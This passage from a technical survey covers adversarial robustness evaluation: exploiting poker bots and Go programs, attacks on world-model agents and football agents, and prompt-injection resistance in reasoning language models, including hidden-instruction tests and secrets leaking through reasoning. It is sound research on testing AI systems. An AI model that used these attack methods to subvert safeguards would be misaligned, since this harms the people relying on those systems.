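Poker researchers measured exploitability before anyone applied these methods to Go. In heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, two players each get two private cards, share up to five public cards, and bet in four rounds. They can bet any number of their remaining chips, so the game has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, too many to compute an exact best response. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced local best response, an approximation that looks only one action ahead.

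The method has access to the victim's strategy but not its private cards. It works as follows:

1. It starts with every possible pair of private cards equally likely. After each action by the victim, it makes a pair more likely if the victim would often take that action with those cards, and less likely otherwise.
2. It computes the chance w of having the better hand at the end, over all the public cards that might still come.
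3. For each bet it considers, it asks how often the victim would fold and updates w for the hands with which the victim would stay in.
4. It chooses the action with the highest expected gain on the assumption that nobody bets again, or folds if no action has a positive expected gain.

For a bet of size a, the expected gain is

U(a) = f · pot + (1 − f) · [ w · (pot + a) − (1 − w) · (asked + a) ]

Here f is the chance that the victim folds, and "asked" is the amount needed to match the victim's current bet. Suppose the pot is 100 chips, the method owes nothing, and its chance of winning is 40%. Passing the turn without betting is worth 40 chips. Suppose also that if the method bet 100 chips, the victim would fold half the time and call otherwise, and that the method would win only 30% of the time when called. The bet is then worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (0.3 × 200 − 0.7 × 100) = 45 chips, which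 is more than 40, so the method bets.

Lisý and Bowling used local best response on programs from the main annual competition for poker bots. Strong results against other programs turned out to reveal almost nothing about the worst case. Matches among the top three programs of 2016 had ended with differences of less than 24 thousandths of a big blind per hand, where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand. Against local best response, every program they tested lost more than 3,180 thousandths per hand, while a player who folded every hand would lose only 750.

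The measured losses depended greatly on which actions the method could take. In the table, a positive number is a loss for the victim. In the rows marked "last two", the method never bet or folded in the first two rounds. The last column is for a program that distinguishes all possible cards but plans for only a few bet sizes. This program played with a smaller stack of chips.

| Actions allowed | Rounds | Hyperborean 2013 | Slumbot 2016 | Program with full card information |
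|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call | All four | 1,048 | 522 | −424 |
| Fold, call, bet the pot or bet everything | Last two | 4,040 | 4,020 | −536 |
| Fold, call and 56 bet sizes | All four | 619 | 763 | 1,607 |
| Fold, call and 56 bet sizes | Last two | 5,062 | 3,763 | 2,403 |

Fewer betting options sometimes gave better results. Adding 56 bet sizes in all four rounds reduced the gain against Hyperborean from 1,048 to 619, and against Slumbot two bet sizes did better than 56 in the last two rounds. Extra options, like a larger perturbation limit, should never make the result worse, so these reversals show that the search was failing. Lisý and Bowling attribute this to the method's short-sightedness. It makes a large bet as soon as one looks profitable, before learning more about the cards, and often drives the victim to fold before the victim has put much into the pot.

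All the positive figures are valid lower bounds on exploitability, so the largest one in each column is the most informative. The last column shows how testing only one setting could mislead. With two bet sizes, local best response lost 536 per hand, although an exact best response limited to those bets would have won 90. With 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds, local best response won 2,403. The program had looked unbeatable because the method had not tried the bets that the program handled badly.

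*DeepStack* (2017) reports that local best response failed to exploit a newer poker program, losing by more than 350 per hand under a variety of settings. The paper suggests that either DeepStack was much less exploitable than earlier programs or a method would have to look further ahead to find its weaknesses. The result makes it unlikely that DeepStack had the glaring faults of the competition programs. But it does not measure the faults that remained, and local best response had already lost to one program with large weaknesses.

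### Learning a best response

Timbers and colleagues replaced the poker-specific assumptions with a trained network and a longer search. Their adversary uses a form of MCTS that chooses its own moves with a rule similar to PUCT and samples the victim's moves from the victim's policy. In poker, it also samples the victim's private cards, using probabilities calculated from the victim's earlier actions. The adversary's network learns from game outcomes and from the moves its search favored.

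They tested the method on simple strategies whose exploitability can be computed exactly. The table covers limit hold'em, a smaller version of the game with fixed bet sizes. Each figure is the sum of the losses from both seats, so a strategy that always folds loses 1,500 rather than the per-seat average of 750.

| Victim | Local best response | Learned best response | Exact value |
|---|---|---|---|
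| Always folds | 1,500 (100%) | 1,500 (100%) | 1,500 |
| Always calls | 2,310 (99%) | 2,270 (97%) | 2,330 |
| Plays at random | 5,690 (65%) | 7,960 (90%) | 8,800 |

Local best response assumes that nobody will bet again. This is exactly true of the victim that always calls, so the method does almost perfectly against it. A random player keeps betting, and against it the method finds less than two-thirds of the exploitability. Someone who tested the method only on the calling strategy would have far too much confidence in it. The learned version does not make this assumption, and its results varied less.

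Exact values also reveal weaknesses in the learned method. Against a random chess player, the learned method achieved only 90% of the result that Timbers and colleagues assumed a perfect opponent would get. A random player is about as weak as a victim can be, so it would not be surprising if the method also failed to fully exploit a strong chess program.

Against a reconstruction of Slumbot, the learned best response won 1,259 per hand while free to bet in every round. Local best response won less than that when it could also bet in any round, but it won 4,020, more than three times the learned method's winnings, when its users didn't let it bet until the third round. Timbers and colleagues conclude that this hand-tuning was important. In this case, people's knowledge of poker made a simple search much more effective than a general method that used far more computation.

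An adversary's progress during training gives some information that its final score does not. In Leduc poker, a very small version of poker, two victims had almost the same exploitability, 1.00 for one that always folds and 1.01 for a rough approximation of perfect play, but the second was harder to learn to exploit. A developer might reasonably care how much effort it takes to find a weakness, but victims that differ in this way can be equally bad in the worst case.

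### Beating AlphaZero at Go

Timbers and colleagues also trained adversaries against two versions of AlphaZero for Go, whose networks had learned to estimate values in different ways. The victim used 800 visits per move, but the adversary's search predicted the victim's replies from the victim's priors alone, because simulating the full search at every turn would have taken far more computation. The adversary therefore planned against a somewhat weaker opponent than the one it faced.

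| AlphaZero version | Wins against the other version | Adversary's wins at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original training method | 23.25% | About 20% |
| Alternative training method | 76.75% | About 40% |

The version that lost most of the direct games seemed harder to exploit. Timbers and colleagues therefore argue that developers should not choose between programs by direct play alone. This is sound advice, but the two win rates are weak evidence for it. If the players took each color equally often, an adversary that wins 20% of games averages −0.6, and one that wins 40% averages −0.2. Perfect play would average at least zero, so neither adversary is close to a best response, and neither result gives a useful lower bound on exploitability. The ranking is right only if training fell short of a best response by a similar amount against both versions.

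Timbers and colleagues trained a much better adversary with a curriculum, starting against AlphaZero with a single visit per move and continuing with 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 visits. They report that this raised the adversary's results to around 90%. Wang and colleagues read the paper's graph as showing 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% against AlphaZero with 800 visits. Even 65% means an average result of 0.3, so the victim was exploitable. Wang and colleagues estimate that this victim played at least as well as a top-200 professional.

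The two training schedules used the same basic method on the same kind of victim. If Timbers and colleagues had stopped after the first, they might have reported that AlphaZero with 800 visits won at least 60% of its games against an opponent trained to beat it. That would have been true but weak evidence about the worst case. Each experiment also used about 128 specialized processors just to play the games, so few people could have checked whether a better adversary existed.

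An adversary with a high win rate might have found a specific flaw in the victim, or it might simply play better Go. Exploitability covers both cases, since a perfect player would also beat an imperfect program. A tester who wants evidence of a specific flaw can look for an adversary that beats the victim but loses to players the victim can beat.

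## What happens in other systems that combine networks with search or planning?

AlphaZero could play Go at a professional level and still lost most of its games to an adversary trained against it. Evidence from a card game, agents with learned world models and simulated football mostly supports the same conclusion as the evidence from Go, that good results against ordinary opponents or default attacks reveal little about the worst case. Work on cooperative games also shows that an attack that always succeeds can be as uninformative as one that always fails.

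### A card game with hidden cards

Legends of Code and Magic is a card game designed for AI competitions. Each player builds a deck of 30 cards, then fights with the cards they draw. Neither player can see the opponent's hand or the order of the decks, so about 2¹⁰¹ hidden situations are possible when the battle begins. The champion program, ByteRL, chooses each move with a neural network alone, without search. Researchers had already trained an opponent that beat it in about 90% of games.

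Rubin (2026), in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic*, built an agent that does search. Its network learned by imitating the runner-up in the 2022 competition. On each turn, the agent:

1. builds up a list of promising plans for the whole turn;
2. guesses W versions of the opponent's hand and deck that fit what it has seen;
3. plays out the plans in these versions, including one reply turn by the opponent;
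4. estimates who is winning in each resulting position, averages over the versions, and plays the plan with the best average.

This kind of search is known to be flawed because it treats the hidden cards in each version as visible. A plan can look good in every version only because the agent would know which follow-up to choose, but in a real game it couldn't tell the versions apart. Rubin measured three properties of the game that predict how much such flaws matter and found all three favorable. But those measurements come from games the agent's network played against itself, and an adversary might steer the agent into unusual positions where the flaws matter more.

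Search made the agent much stronger. It won 51.35% of 10,000 games against ByteRL, with identical decks on both sides, while the same network without search won 26.8%. Rubin then trained a separate attacker against each of three fixed victims:

| Victim | Wins against ByteRL | Attacker's wins at the end of training | Attacker's highest win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteRL, no search | About 50% | 90.1% | 97.0% |
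| Search with 16 versions | 50.5% | 61.9% | 65.0% |
| Search with 64 versions | 56.6% | 69.3% | 74.5% |

The first two agents are evenly matched in direct play, but their results against a trained attacker differ by 28 percentage points. This comparison is only approximate, because the agent that won 50.5% of its games against ByteRL used 64 versions and didn't know the opponent's deck, while the agent under attack used 16 and knew the deck.

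Rubin credits search with the improved resistance, but ByteRL also has a different network. To isolate the effect of search, someone would have to attack the searching agent's own network with search turned off, and Rubin reports no such test.

The study also ran only one attack per victim. Training depends on random choices, so a second run could produce a stronger or weaker attacker. The agent with 64 versions did 7.4 points worse under attack than the one with 16, which could be an effect of the extra versions or ordinary variation between runs. Each attacker trained until its win rate leveled off, but 61.9% is only a lower bound on what a best response would win, though it is enough to show that the searching agent is exploitable. Rubin did not attack the version that played the 10,000 official games, which searched more than either victim.

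### Agents with learned world models

A world model is a network that predicts how a situation will change after each possible action. Agents in the Dreamer family practice in situations predicted by their world model during training, then choose actions with an ordinary policy network. TD-MPC2, another agent with a world model, also uses its model to compare plans while it acts. When these agents take camera images or game screens as input, an attacker can use a gradient to alter the pixels, which isn't possible on a Go board. The attacker's main difficulty is choosing good settings for the attack, since testing each combination requires playing whole episodes.

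Guo, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *WMAttack*, argue that weak, manually tuned attacks make these agents look more robust than they are. Their program automates the choice. It can use the four attacks from AutoAttack or one designed for world models, and it also chooses the perturbation limit, the number of steps and how to divide effort between frames. It scores each combination as

score = D + 0.25F − 0.15 log(1 + T) − 0.05V

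D is the loss of reward, F is the share of the agent's actions that the attack changes, T is the running time, and V measures how much the result varies between episodes. The loss of reward is

D = (normal reward − reward under attack) / (|normal reward| + 1)

The search first summarizes how the agent behaves on the new task and retrieves settings that worked on similar tasks. It tries these settings in short runs and repeats the most promising ones over more episodes. A small language model then uses the results to suggest changes, such as more steps or a larger limit, and the cycle continues until the budget runs out.

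Guo and colleagues compared this with random search and with an earlier automated search method that uses feedback but no retrieval. The table shows how much reward DreamerV3 lost on average.

| Search method | 26 Atari games | 25 Atari games, without PrivateEye | 20 control tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.446 | 0.413 | 0.352 |
| Feedback only | 0.497 | 0.418 | 0.319 |
| WMAttack | 1.034 | 0.789 | 0.682 |

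The loss can exceed 1 because an attack can push the total reward below zero. In the game PrivateEye the loss reached 7.146, which accounts for much of WMAttack's Atari average, but WMAttack still leads clearly without that game. Some single tasks also show a large difference between attacks. For example, when the agent had to catch a ball in a cup, it lost about 5% of its reward under random search, 7% under feedback only and 87% under WMAttack.

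The results support the general argument about weak attacks, but they don't directly test hand-tuned attacks, because both competing attacks were automated. The comparison also doesn't hold the size of the change fixed, so some of the extra damage may come from larger changes rather than a better search. On 14 of the 26 Atari games, the best attack changed pixels by 20/255 or more, and on six of those it exceeded 20/255, the top of the paper's stated range. On the control tasks, all the best attacks used 10/255.

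It is also unclear why WMAttack works. In a separate test on Atari, the full method caused an average loss of 0.665, and a version without retrieval or the feedback procedure caused 0.615. The choice of language model mattered more. Across six models, the average loss on Atari ranged from 0.715 to 1.034. The main results use the best of the six.

On two tasks, the Atari game Freeway and a swinging pendulum, none of the three searches reduced the agent's reward, although WMAttack's best attacks changed about half of its actions. The agent may have been robust, or the searches may have missed an effective attack. The agent may also have earned nothing even without an attack, leaving no reward to reduce.

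The choice of which part of an agent to attack also matters. *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on different parts of four Dreamer-style agents across 20 tasks. Attacks on an agent's estimates of future reward or its internal picture of the world could do as much damage as attacks on its choice of action. Defenses that compress, smooth or add noise to the image helped little against adaptive attacks, much as JPEG compression had failed to protect image classifiers in 2018.

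### Varied failures in simulated football

A trained adversary usually finds one way to win and repeats it, but developers who want to fix a system also need to know about its other weaknesses. Quality-diversity search looks for these by keeping the best example of each kind instead of only the best overall. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) applies it to TiZero, a program that had trained for 45 days to play 11-a-side football in a simulator. The paper's method, MADRID, searches for starting positions of the players and the ball from which TiZero plays badly. It needs no gradient from TiZero and trains no adversary.

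To decide what counts as playing badly, MADRID compares TiZero with 51 reference teams: 48 versions saved during TiZero's own training and three simple programmed bots. It estimates TiZero's regret, which is how much better a reference team does from the same position:

regret = V(reference, TiZero) − V(TiZero, TiZero)

V is the average result of four short games, each counted as 1 if the first team scores, −1 if the second does and 0 if neither does. Suppose the reference team scores in three of its four games and neither side scores in the fourth, so its value is 0.75. If neither side scores when TiZero plays itself from that position, the regret is 0.75. If the first team concedes in all four of those games, the regret is 1.75, which was among the highest values MADRID found. A position that is hopeless for every team has a regret of zero, since the reference team does no better than TiZero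 there.

The search is based on an algorithm called MAP-Elites and works as follows:

1. It divides the field into 160 cells according to where the ball is, with a separate grid for each reference team. That makes 8,160 cells in all.
2. It fills some of the cells with random positions.
3. It picks a saved position and moves the players and the ball by small random amounts.
4. It estimates the regret of the new position and finds the cell that matches the ball's new location.
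5. It saves the position there if the cell is empty or the new regret is higher than the old one, then returns to the third step.

Suppose the cell in front of one goal holds a position with a regret of 1.0, and a cell near midfield holds one with 0.25. MADRID keeps both, while a search for the single worst position would drop the second, even though a small change to it may later reveal a different mistake. Samvelyan and colleagues compared MADRID with a search that filled the same grid using only new random positions. That search did about as well at first but then fell behind, because it couldn't build on the positions it had already found. Random positions without a grid gave a slightly negative average regret, since TiZero is usually better than the reference teams.

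In about 90% of the positions that MADRID saved, a weaker team did better than TiZero. TiZero passed to teammates who were clearly offside, shot from narrow angles instead of passing, and sometimes kicked the ball into its own goal. Its defenders always sprinted and tried to block opponents rather than tackle them, so a slow-moving attacker could get past three of them and score.

The estimated regrets are probably somewhat too high, because football in the simulator is partly random and each cell keeps the highest estimate it has seen. A reference team that scores in half its games from some position will score in all four test games one time in 16, and the search favors such lucky results. Playing more games from each saved position would correct this. However, a better reference team might expose larger mistakes, which would raise the estimates.

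An opponent might not be able to reach MADRID's positions in a real game, as with the altered Go boards that Lan and colleagues studied. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2025) extends the idea behind MADRID to language models, using evolutionary search to find varied prompts that produce unwanted answers. A tester can type any prompt, so reaching the bad situation is much less of a problem.

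### An adversary that always succeeds

In a cooperative game, both players share the same score. An adversary trained to lower the victim's score can therefore do so by ruining the game for both. Suppose two players each choose left or right. They score 1 if they match and 0 if they don't, but the second player can also walk away, in which case both lose 1 point.

| Victim | Partner goes left | Partner goes right | Partner walks away |
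|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes left | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Goes left or right at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

An adversary that minimizes the victim's score always walks away, so both victims get −1. The attack succeeds completely, but it doesn't show that the first victim has a weakness the second lacks. Neither victim could learn anything from it either, because no choice would improve its score. It is like an attack on an image classifier that is allowed to turn every picture gray.

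*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) calls this self-sabotage and rules it out by requiring the adversary to be rational, which means that its strategy must be a best response to some partner it could have. The adversary may go right, because that is the best response to a partner who goes right, but it may not walk away, because that is never a best response. A rational adversary goes right against the victim that always goes left, and the resulting score of 0 exposes the victim's real weakness. The requirement changes nothing in a zero-sum game, because hurting the victim is already in the adversary's interest.

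To enforce the requirement, Lauffer and colleagues give the adversary a training partner called a manipulator. The adversary learns only to score well with the manipulator, which keeps it rational. The manipulator acts so that the adversary learns habits that will work badly with the victim. To do this, it computes how changing its play would alter what the adversary learns next. After training, Lauffer and colleagues discard the manipulator and test the adversary with the victim.

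They tried several attacks in a game where two players score by collecting coins of the same color. The table shows each victim's average reward. The second rational adversary looks for behavior that another agent handles well but the victim doesn't.

| Victim's training method | Reward in training | Plain adversary | Rational adversary, lowest reward | Rational adversary, highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
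| Self-play | 0.98 | 0.0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Plain adversarial training | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial training, rational adversary | 0.65 | 0.0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Regret-based training, rational adversary | 0.93 | 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The plain adversary collected no coins and held every victim to zero, so its results can't distinguish the agent that learned to cooperate almost perfectly from the one that learned nothing. Plain adversarial training produced the second agent, which had nothing to learn because its partner sabotaged it.

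The self-play row also contains an ordinary failed attack. The rational adversary that tried to minimize the victim's reward only reduced it to 0.96, although the other adversary reduced it to 0.16 with a strategy the first could also have used.

A second example comes from Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare meals in a small kitchen. One self-play agent scored 240 with a copy of itself but only 4.6 with a rational adversary. The agent's play relied on both cooks moving around each other clockwise, and the adversary moved counterclockwise, so they blocked each other. Moving counterclockwise is sensible with a partner who does the same, and a human partner might well choose it.

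### Language models that reason for longer

Many language models can now use more computation on a question by writing a longer chain of reasoning before they answer. Whether this makes them harder to attack depends on the task and what the attacker can see.

The best evidence that longer reasoning helps comes from OpenAI. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied how long two models, o1-preview and o1-mini, reasoned and how much effort the attacker made. In one task, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while ignoring attacker-controlled text that pushed it toward the answer 42. On tasks like this, with a clear right answer, the attacker's success rate often fell toward zero as the model reasoned for longer. The improvement was unreliable when the rules were open to interpretation, because attackers asking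 for help with misuse often found a wording that did not clearly break them, and longer reasoning couldn't resolve the ambiguity.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found a similar pattern in twelve open models. They raised the reasoning limit from 100 to 16,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). As the limit rose, the share of an attacker's hidden instructions that QwQ-32B ignored grew from about 35% to about 75%. Resistance to plainly harmful requests hardly changed. These tests used fixed collections of attacks, not adaptive ones.

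The result reversed when Wu and colleagues counted what appeared in the reasoning itself. For one model, the share of cases without signs of a successful attack fell from about 90% to below 20% as the reasoning grew longer. If each token has at least a probability p of revealing something harmful, whatever came before it, the chance that L tokens reveal it at least once is at least

1 − (1 − p)ᴸ

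With p at one in 10,000, this is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. How much the leak matters depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker trying to steal a secret password has completely succeeded if it appears in the visible reasoning. A hidden instruction that the model repeats but doesn't follow may do no harm, although it could if the model can use outside tools while it reasons.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) offers a possible explanation for some of the mixed results. It proposes that extra reasoning helps more when an attacked input resembles the model's training data, and so adds the most robustness to models that are already robust. If that is right, longer reasoning would not make a fragile model robust.

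Two papers give further reason for caution, although they concern ordinary mistakes rather than attacks. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) links longer reasoning to models abandoning correct answers. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tests whether longer reasoning reduces cognitive biases, as careful deliberation should, and reports results that cast doubt on the comparison between the two.

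These results don't show how tree search would affect robustness. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) distinguishes extending one chain of reasoning from searching over many unfinished chains and continuing those that score well. Wu and colleagues lengthened a single chain. A search would add a scoring step, which an attacker might also be able to fool.

### Results that rest on one system

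All of MADRID's findings concern TiZero. WMAttack caused average losses of 0.40 to 0.62 on three agents besides DreamerV3, but Guo and colleagues compared it with rival searches only on DreamerV3. The collapse from 240 to 4.6 in Overcooked was measured on one agent in one kitchen layout, while the coin game results cover seven victims. In the card game, the evidence that search helps against a trained attacker comes from one agent. The attack on ByteRL is better established, since two teams ran it separately and their attackers reached win rates of 90.4% and 90.1%. The benefit of longer reasoning has the widest support, with fourteen models across the two main studies, but none of those models is recent.

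## What may be concluded when no failure is found?

A search that finds no failure makes a flaw less likely, but how much less depends on the quality of the search. Let p be the probability that a system has a flaw before the search, and let d be the probability that the search would find the flaw if there were one. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a flaw after an unsuccessful search is

p(1 − d) / ( p(1 − d) + 1 − p )

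The table shows the results when a flaw is 90% likely beforehand.

| Search | Chance of finding an existing flaw | Probability of a flaw if it finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| A million random trials, for a failure that occurs one time in a billion | 0.1% | 90% |
| Weak attack | 20% | 88% |
| Five weak attacks that fail independently | 67% | 75% |
| Strong attack | 95% | 31% |

To bring the probability down to 5%, a search would need a 99.4% chance of finding the flaw. The starting figure of 90% is reasonable for a new image defense, since attackers have broken most of the earlier ones. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* likewise argues that researchers should presume a defense is not robust until its evaluation gives good reason to think otherwise.

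Carlini and colleagues write that if a powerful adversary can't make a system fail, this is strong evidence that chance events won't either. The calculation supports this only if the adversary is powerful, so testers need to measure d, the power of the search.

Repeating an attack is a poor substitute for measuring how likely it is to find a flaw, because the attempts often fail for the same reason. Suppose a tester starts with a 90% probability that a defense has a flaw and a 50% probability that the defense has completely disabled the attack. If the attack works, it has a 95% chance of finding a flaw that exists. One failed run lowers the probability of a flaw to 83%, and a second lowers it only to 82%. If the tester had confirmed that the attack works, a single failed run would have lowered it to 31%.

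### Testing the attack on a planted flaw

The active test described earlier, which plants an error and checks whether an attack finds it, can also estimate the attack's power. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* plants the errors by replacing the network's last layer. For each test image, the tester:

1. makes random altered copies, some well inside the permitted range and some at its edge;
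2. passes the original and the copies through the network's other layers, which stay as they were;
3. trains a new last layer to give the original and the inner copies one label and the edge copies another, skipping the image if the layer can't separate them perfectly;
4. runs the original attack on the new model, along with a random search that makes about as many tries.

Each edge copy is a known adversarial example, so a good attack should succeed nearly every time. The paper sets the pass mark at 95%. If the random search does almost as well as the attack, the planted examples were too easy to find. The tester can make them harder by training on more inner copies, or by moving the boundary between the two labels closer to the edge copies.

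The paper applied this test to the original evaluations of thirteen published defenses that stronger attacks have broken. Eleven evaluations failed the test. One attack found the planted example only 4% of the time, because the network kept updating some of its internal statistics while under attack. Freezing those statistics and increasing the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75 raised that rate to 100%. The corrected attack cut the defense's robust accuracy from 60.15% to at most 1%.

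Two weak evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack tried to move images away from the model's predicted label instead of the correct label, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test could not catch this because the altered model always labels the original image correctly. In the other, random search succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy. Four of the stronger attacks that broke these defenses also failed the test, which suggests that even better attacks exist.

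The test works for attacks that use no gradient, but it is hard to apply to a Go program. A tester could retrain the last layer so that the program misjudges one position, but an adversary might have no way to reach that position by legal play. Testers can instead use victims whose weaknesses they already know, such as simple poker strategies whose exploitability researchers can compute. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) trained adversaries against hardened versions of KataGo, which had learned from examples of earlier attacks, using a method that had already won 97% of its games against an earlier version that used 4,096 visits per move. That record shows that the method can find a large flaw in an unhardened program, but it could be much less effective at finding smaller flaws.

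### Adapting the other checks to planners

Image researchers have used versions of all the checks in the table, but several need changes before they can be used on a planner.

| Check | Image classifier | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Attack a system with a known flaw | Plant an adversarial example | Use a simple strategy or an older version that lost |
| Give the attacker more | Larger changes or more steps | More kinds of move, more search or more training |
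| Start from several points | Random points in the permitted range | Different earlier adversaries |
| Plot success against cost | Number of attack steps | Computation used to train the adversary |
| Attack the finished system | Defense and classifier together | Network and search together |

The rule that extra options should never reduce success also applies to planners, and it helped reveal a flaw in the poker search that won less when it could make more kinds of bet. But the rule covers only the attacker's options. Reducing the victim's search changes the victim's strategy, so an adversary trained against the full search may do better or worse against the reduced one.

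Starting from several points takes much more compute when the target is a planner. Restarting PGD from a random point takes almost none, but training a new Go adversary can take more than a thousand GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day). Tseng and colleagues therefore started from earlier adversaries, most of which could already beat KataGo with a ring attack, in which the program misjudges the safety of a ring-shaped group of its own stones and loses it. When they started instead from an early version that had not learned this strategy, the new adversary found a different flaw. It got KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit, and it won 91% of games against a hardened network using 512 visits.

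A plot of success against compute can show that an attack stopped too early. If the curve levels off, though, the victim may be robust or the adversary may be stuck. One adversary leveled off in training at a 4% win rate against a hardened KataGo with 4,096 visits. Another adversary, with more training and a different starting point, won 59% of games against the same network.

The results of separate attacks also combine differently in image classification and Go. Someone testing an image classifier can run two attacks on each image and count the image as successfully attacked if either works. An attacker in Go must choose one adversary before each game, so having two adversaries that each win 40% of games does not give an 80% chance of winning.

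Athalye and colleagues compare a final adaptive attack to a machine-learning model's final test on data its developers have not used before. If the defense changes afterward, someone must attack the new version. KataGo's developer added examples of the ring attack to its training, and the new networks defended well against the adversary that had first used it. But adversaries retrained against two of the new networks won 65% and 75% of games at 4,096 visits.

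### Does a more expensive attack mean a more robust system?

Athalye and colleagues, as described earlier, say no, provided the attack succeeds in the end. Tseng and colleagues treat the cost of an attack as one measure of robustness. For a victim that spends a fixed amount of computation on each move, they define

R = the least computation needed to train an adversary that wins at least a given share of games

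The adversary may not spend more computation per move than the victim does. Without this condition, an attacker could win simply by searching longer.

The two groups disagree partly because they have different threat models:

| | Image classifier (Athalye and colleagues) | Go program (Tseng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker may do | Change an image within a set limit | Make any legal moves |
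| Access | White-box | Gray-box |
| When no successful attack exists | No permitted change causes an error | The victim plays perfectly |
| Role of cost | Irrelevant if an attack exists | Measures robustness |

A classifier can be completely robust on an image, because it may classify every permitted variation of that image correctly. Whether it does is independent of how long an error takes to find. In Go, by contrast, any program that plays imperfectly loses to some legal strategy. Nobody knows how to play perfectly on a full-sized board, so a winning strategy would exist against every program in use, although the effort needed to find one can differ between programs.

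Tseng and colleagues point out that the compute needed to train a successful attacker can never be unlimited. A program wins half its games against itself, so an attacker can reach a 50% win rate by repeating the victim's training. A white-box attacker can copy the victim's weights without any training, so the measure is informative only if the attacker can't see the weights. Against three hardened KataGo networks, the adversaries that won more than half their games with the least training compute used between 5% and 9% as much as their victims, although two of these results are for victims using only 512 visits.

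*Approximate Exploitability* also favors considering how much effort it takes to find a failure. A best response always beats both a chess program that loses only to one very clever line of play and a program that always resigns, but the first program is better.

But the effort needed to beat a program depends on where the attacker starts. Tseng and colleagues built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of network, and trained an adversary that beat it in 78% of games. Training the adversary took 467% as much computation as training the program if we include the older adversary it started from, but less than 100% if we count only the additional training. An attack also takes much less effort once it is known. A human expert reproduced several of the attacks by hand.

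A victim can look strong because its adversary began training from a poor starting point. In an early version of *Approximate Exploitability*, an adversary learned to beat a chess program trained on 50,000 batches of data, but not versions trained on 100,000 or more. The paper attributes this to the adversary never winning against the stronger versions, which left it nothing to learn from. It suggests starting the adversary from a network already trained on the victim's own games.

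Failed attacks therefore prove little even when we only want to measure how much compute a successful attack needs. If an adversary succeeds after 1,000 GPU-days of training, the compute needed is at most 1,000 GPU-days. If it fails, the compute needed could still be less than that, because a different training method might have succeeded sooner.

Tseng and colleagues also propose a standard that does not depend on the resources an attack requires. A program is "human-robust" if a person of ordinary skill could not take over at any point and reliably get a much better result. An observer who knows how the game will go chooses when the person takes over, but the person does not have that knowledge. The hardened KataGo networks failed this test because amateurs can defend against the attacks almost every time. For the ring attacks, they only need to capture the small group inside the ring before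 the ring is lost.

### Guarantees that don't depend on a failed search

A certificate removes the need to estimate an attack's power. Randomized smoothing obtains one by changing the model so that it adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and averages the answers.

Suppose a one-pixel model is wrong only for values between 0.530 and 0.532, and the smoothed model averages over all values within 0.05 of the input. At 0.52 it averages over values from 0.47 to 0.57, and wrong answers make up 2% of that range. If an attacker moves the pixel by s, the range gains a strip of width s at one end and loses an equal strip at the other. The share of wrong answers can therefore rise by at most s/0.10, wherever the errors are. It can't reach 50% unless the pixel moves by at least 0.048, so the smoothed model is robust to any change of up to 0.04.

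*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves a general result of this kind, which holds even if someone designed the original model maliciously. The guarantee covers only changes that are small compared with the noise, and more noise makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. In practice, the defender also has to estimate the average from a limited number of noisy copies, which leaves a small chance of error. In 2022, defenses with certificates were still less robust than adversarial training, according to *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*.

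Smoothing is hard to apply to Go, where adding or removing one stone can change who is winning. The exact solvers described earlier for small networks and tree ensembles need no change to the model, but they become too slow as models grow.

For games, the equivalent of exact verification is computing the best response to the victim. The tester works backward from every possible end of the game, taking the best available result on the attacker's turns and averaging the results by the victim's move probabilities on the victim's turns. If the game has hidden cards, the attacker must also make the same choice in all situations it can't tell apart. This guarantees that no opponent can do better against that victim.

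The tester doesn't need to know how a perfect player would do, because in a zero-sum game the value of perfect play cancels out when the results from both seats are added. Suppose that under perfect play the first player scores 0.1 and the second scores −0.1. A best response scores 0.5 when the victim plays second and 0.3 when the victim plays first. The victim does 0.4 worse than perfect play in each seat, or 0.8 in total, which is also the sum of the attacker's two scores.

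*Approximate Exploitability* showed that an ordinary match can reveal little about how exploitable an agent is. Against a Leduc poker agent trained by a standard method, a nearly perfect player won only 30% of what a best response would have won. Exact calculation showed that the agent was slightly more exploitable than one that plays at random. A nearly perfect player avoids losing but doesn't look for its opponent's mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, perfect play means choosing at random, which only breaks even on average against someone who always plays rock.

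The exact calculation takes 30 microseconds in Leduc poker, compared with 150 seconds for the learned approximation. But the exact calculation is barely feasible for limit hold'em, which has about 10¹⁴ decision points, and infeasible for no-limit hold'em and Go.

### Searching over descriptions of inputs

A search can also miss a failure because the attacker cannot construct the input that triggers it. Suppose a program misbehaves only when it receives the prime factors of a particular 600-digit number. Nobody may be able to find those factors, but someone who reads the code can see what the program would do if it received them.

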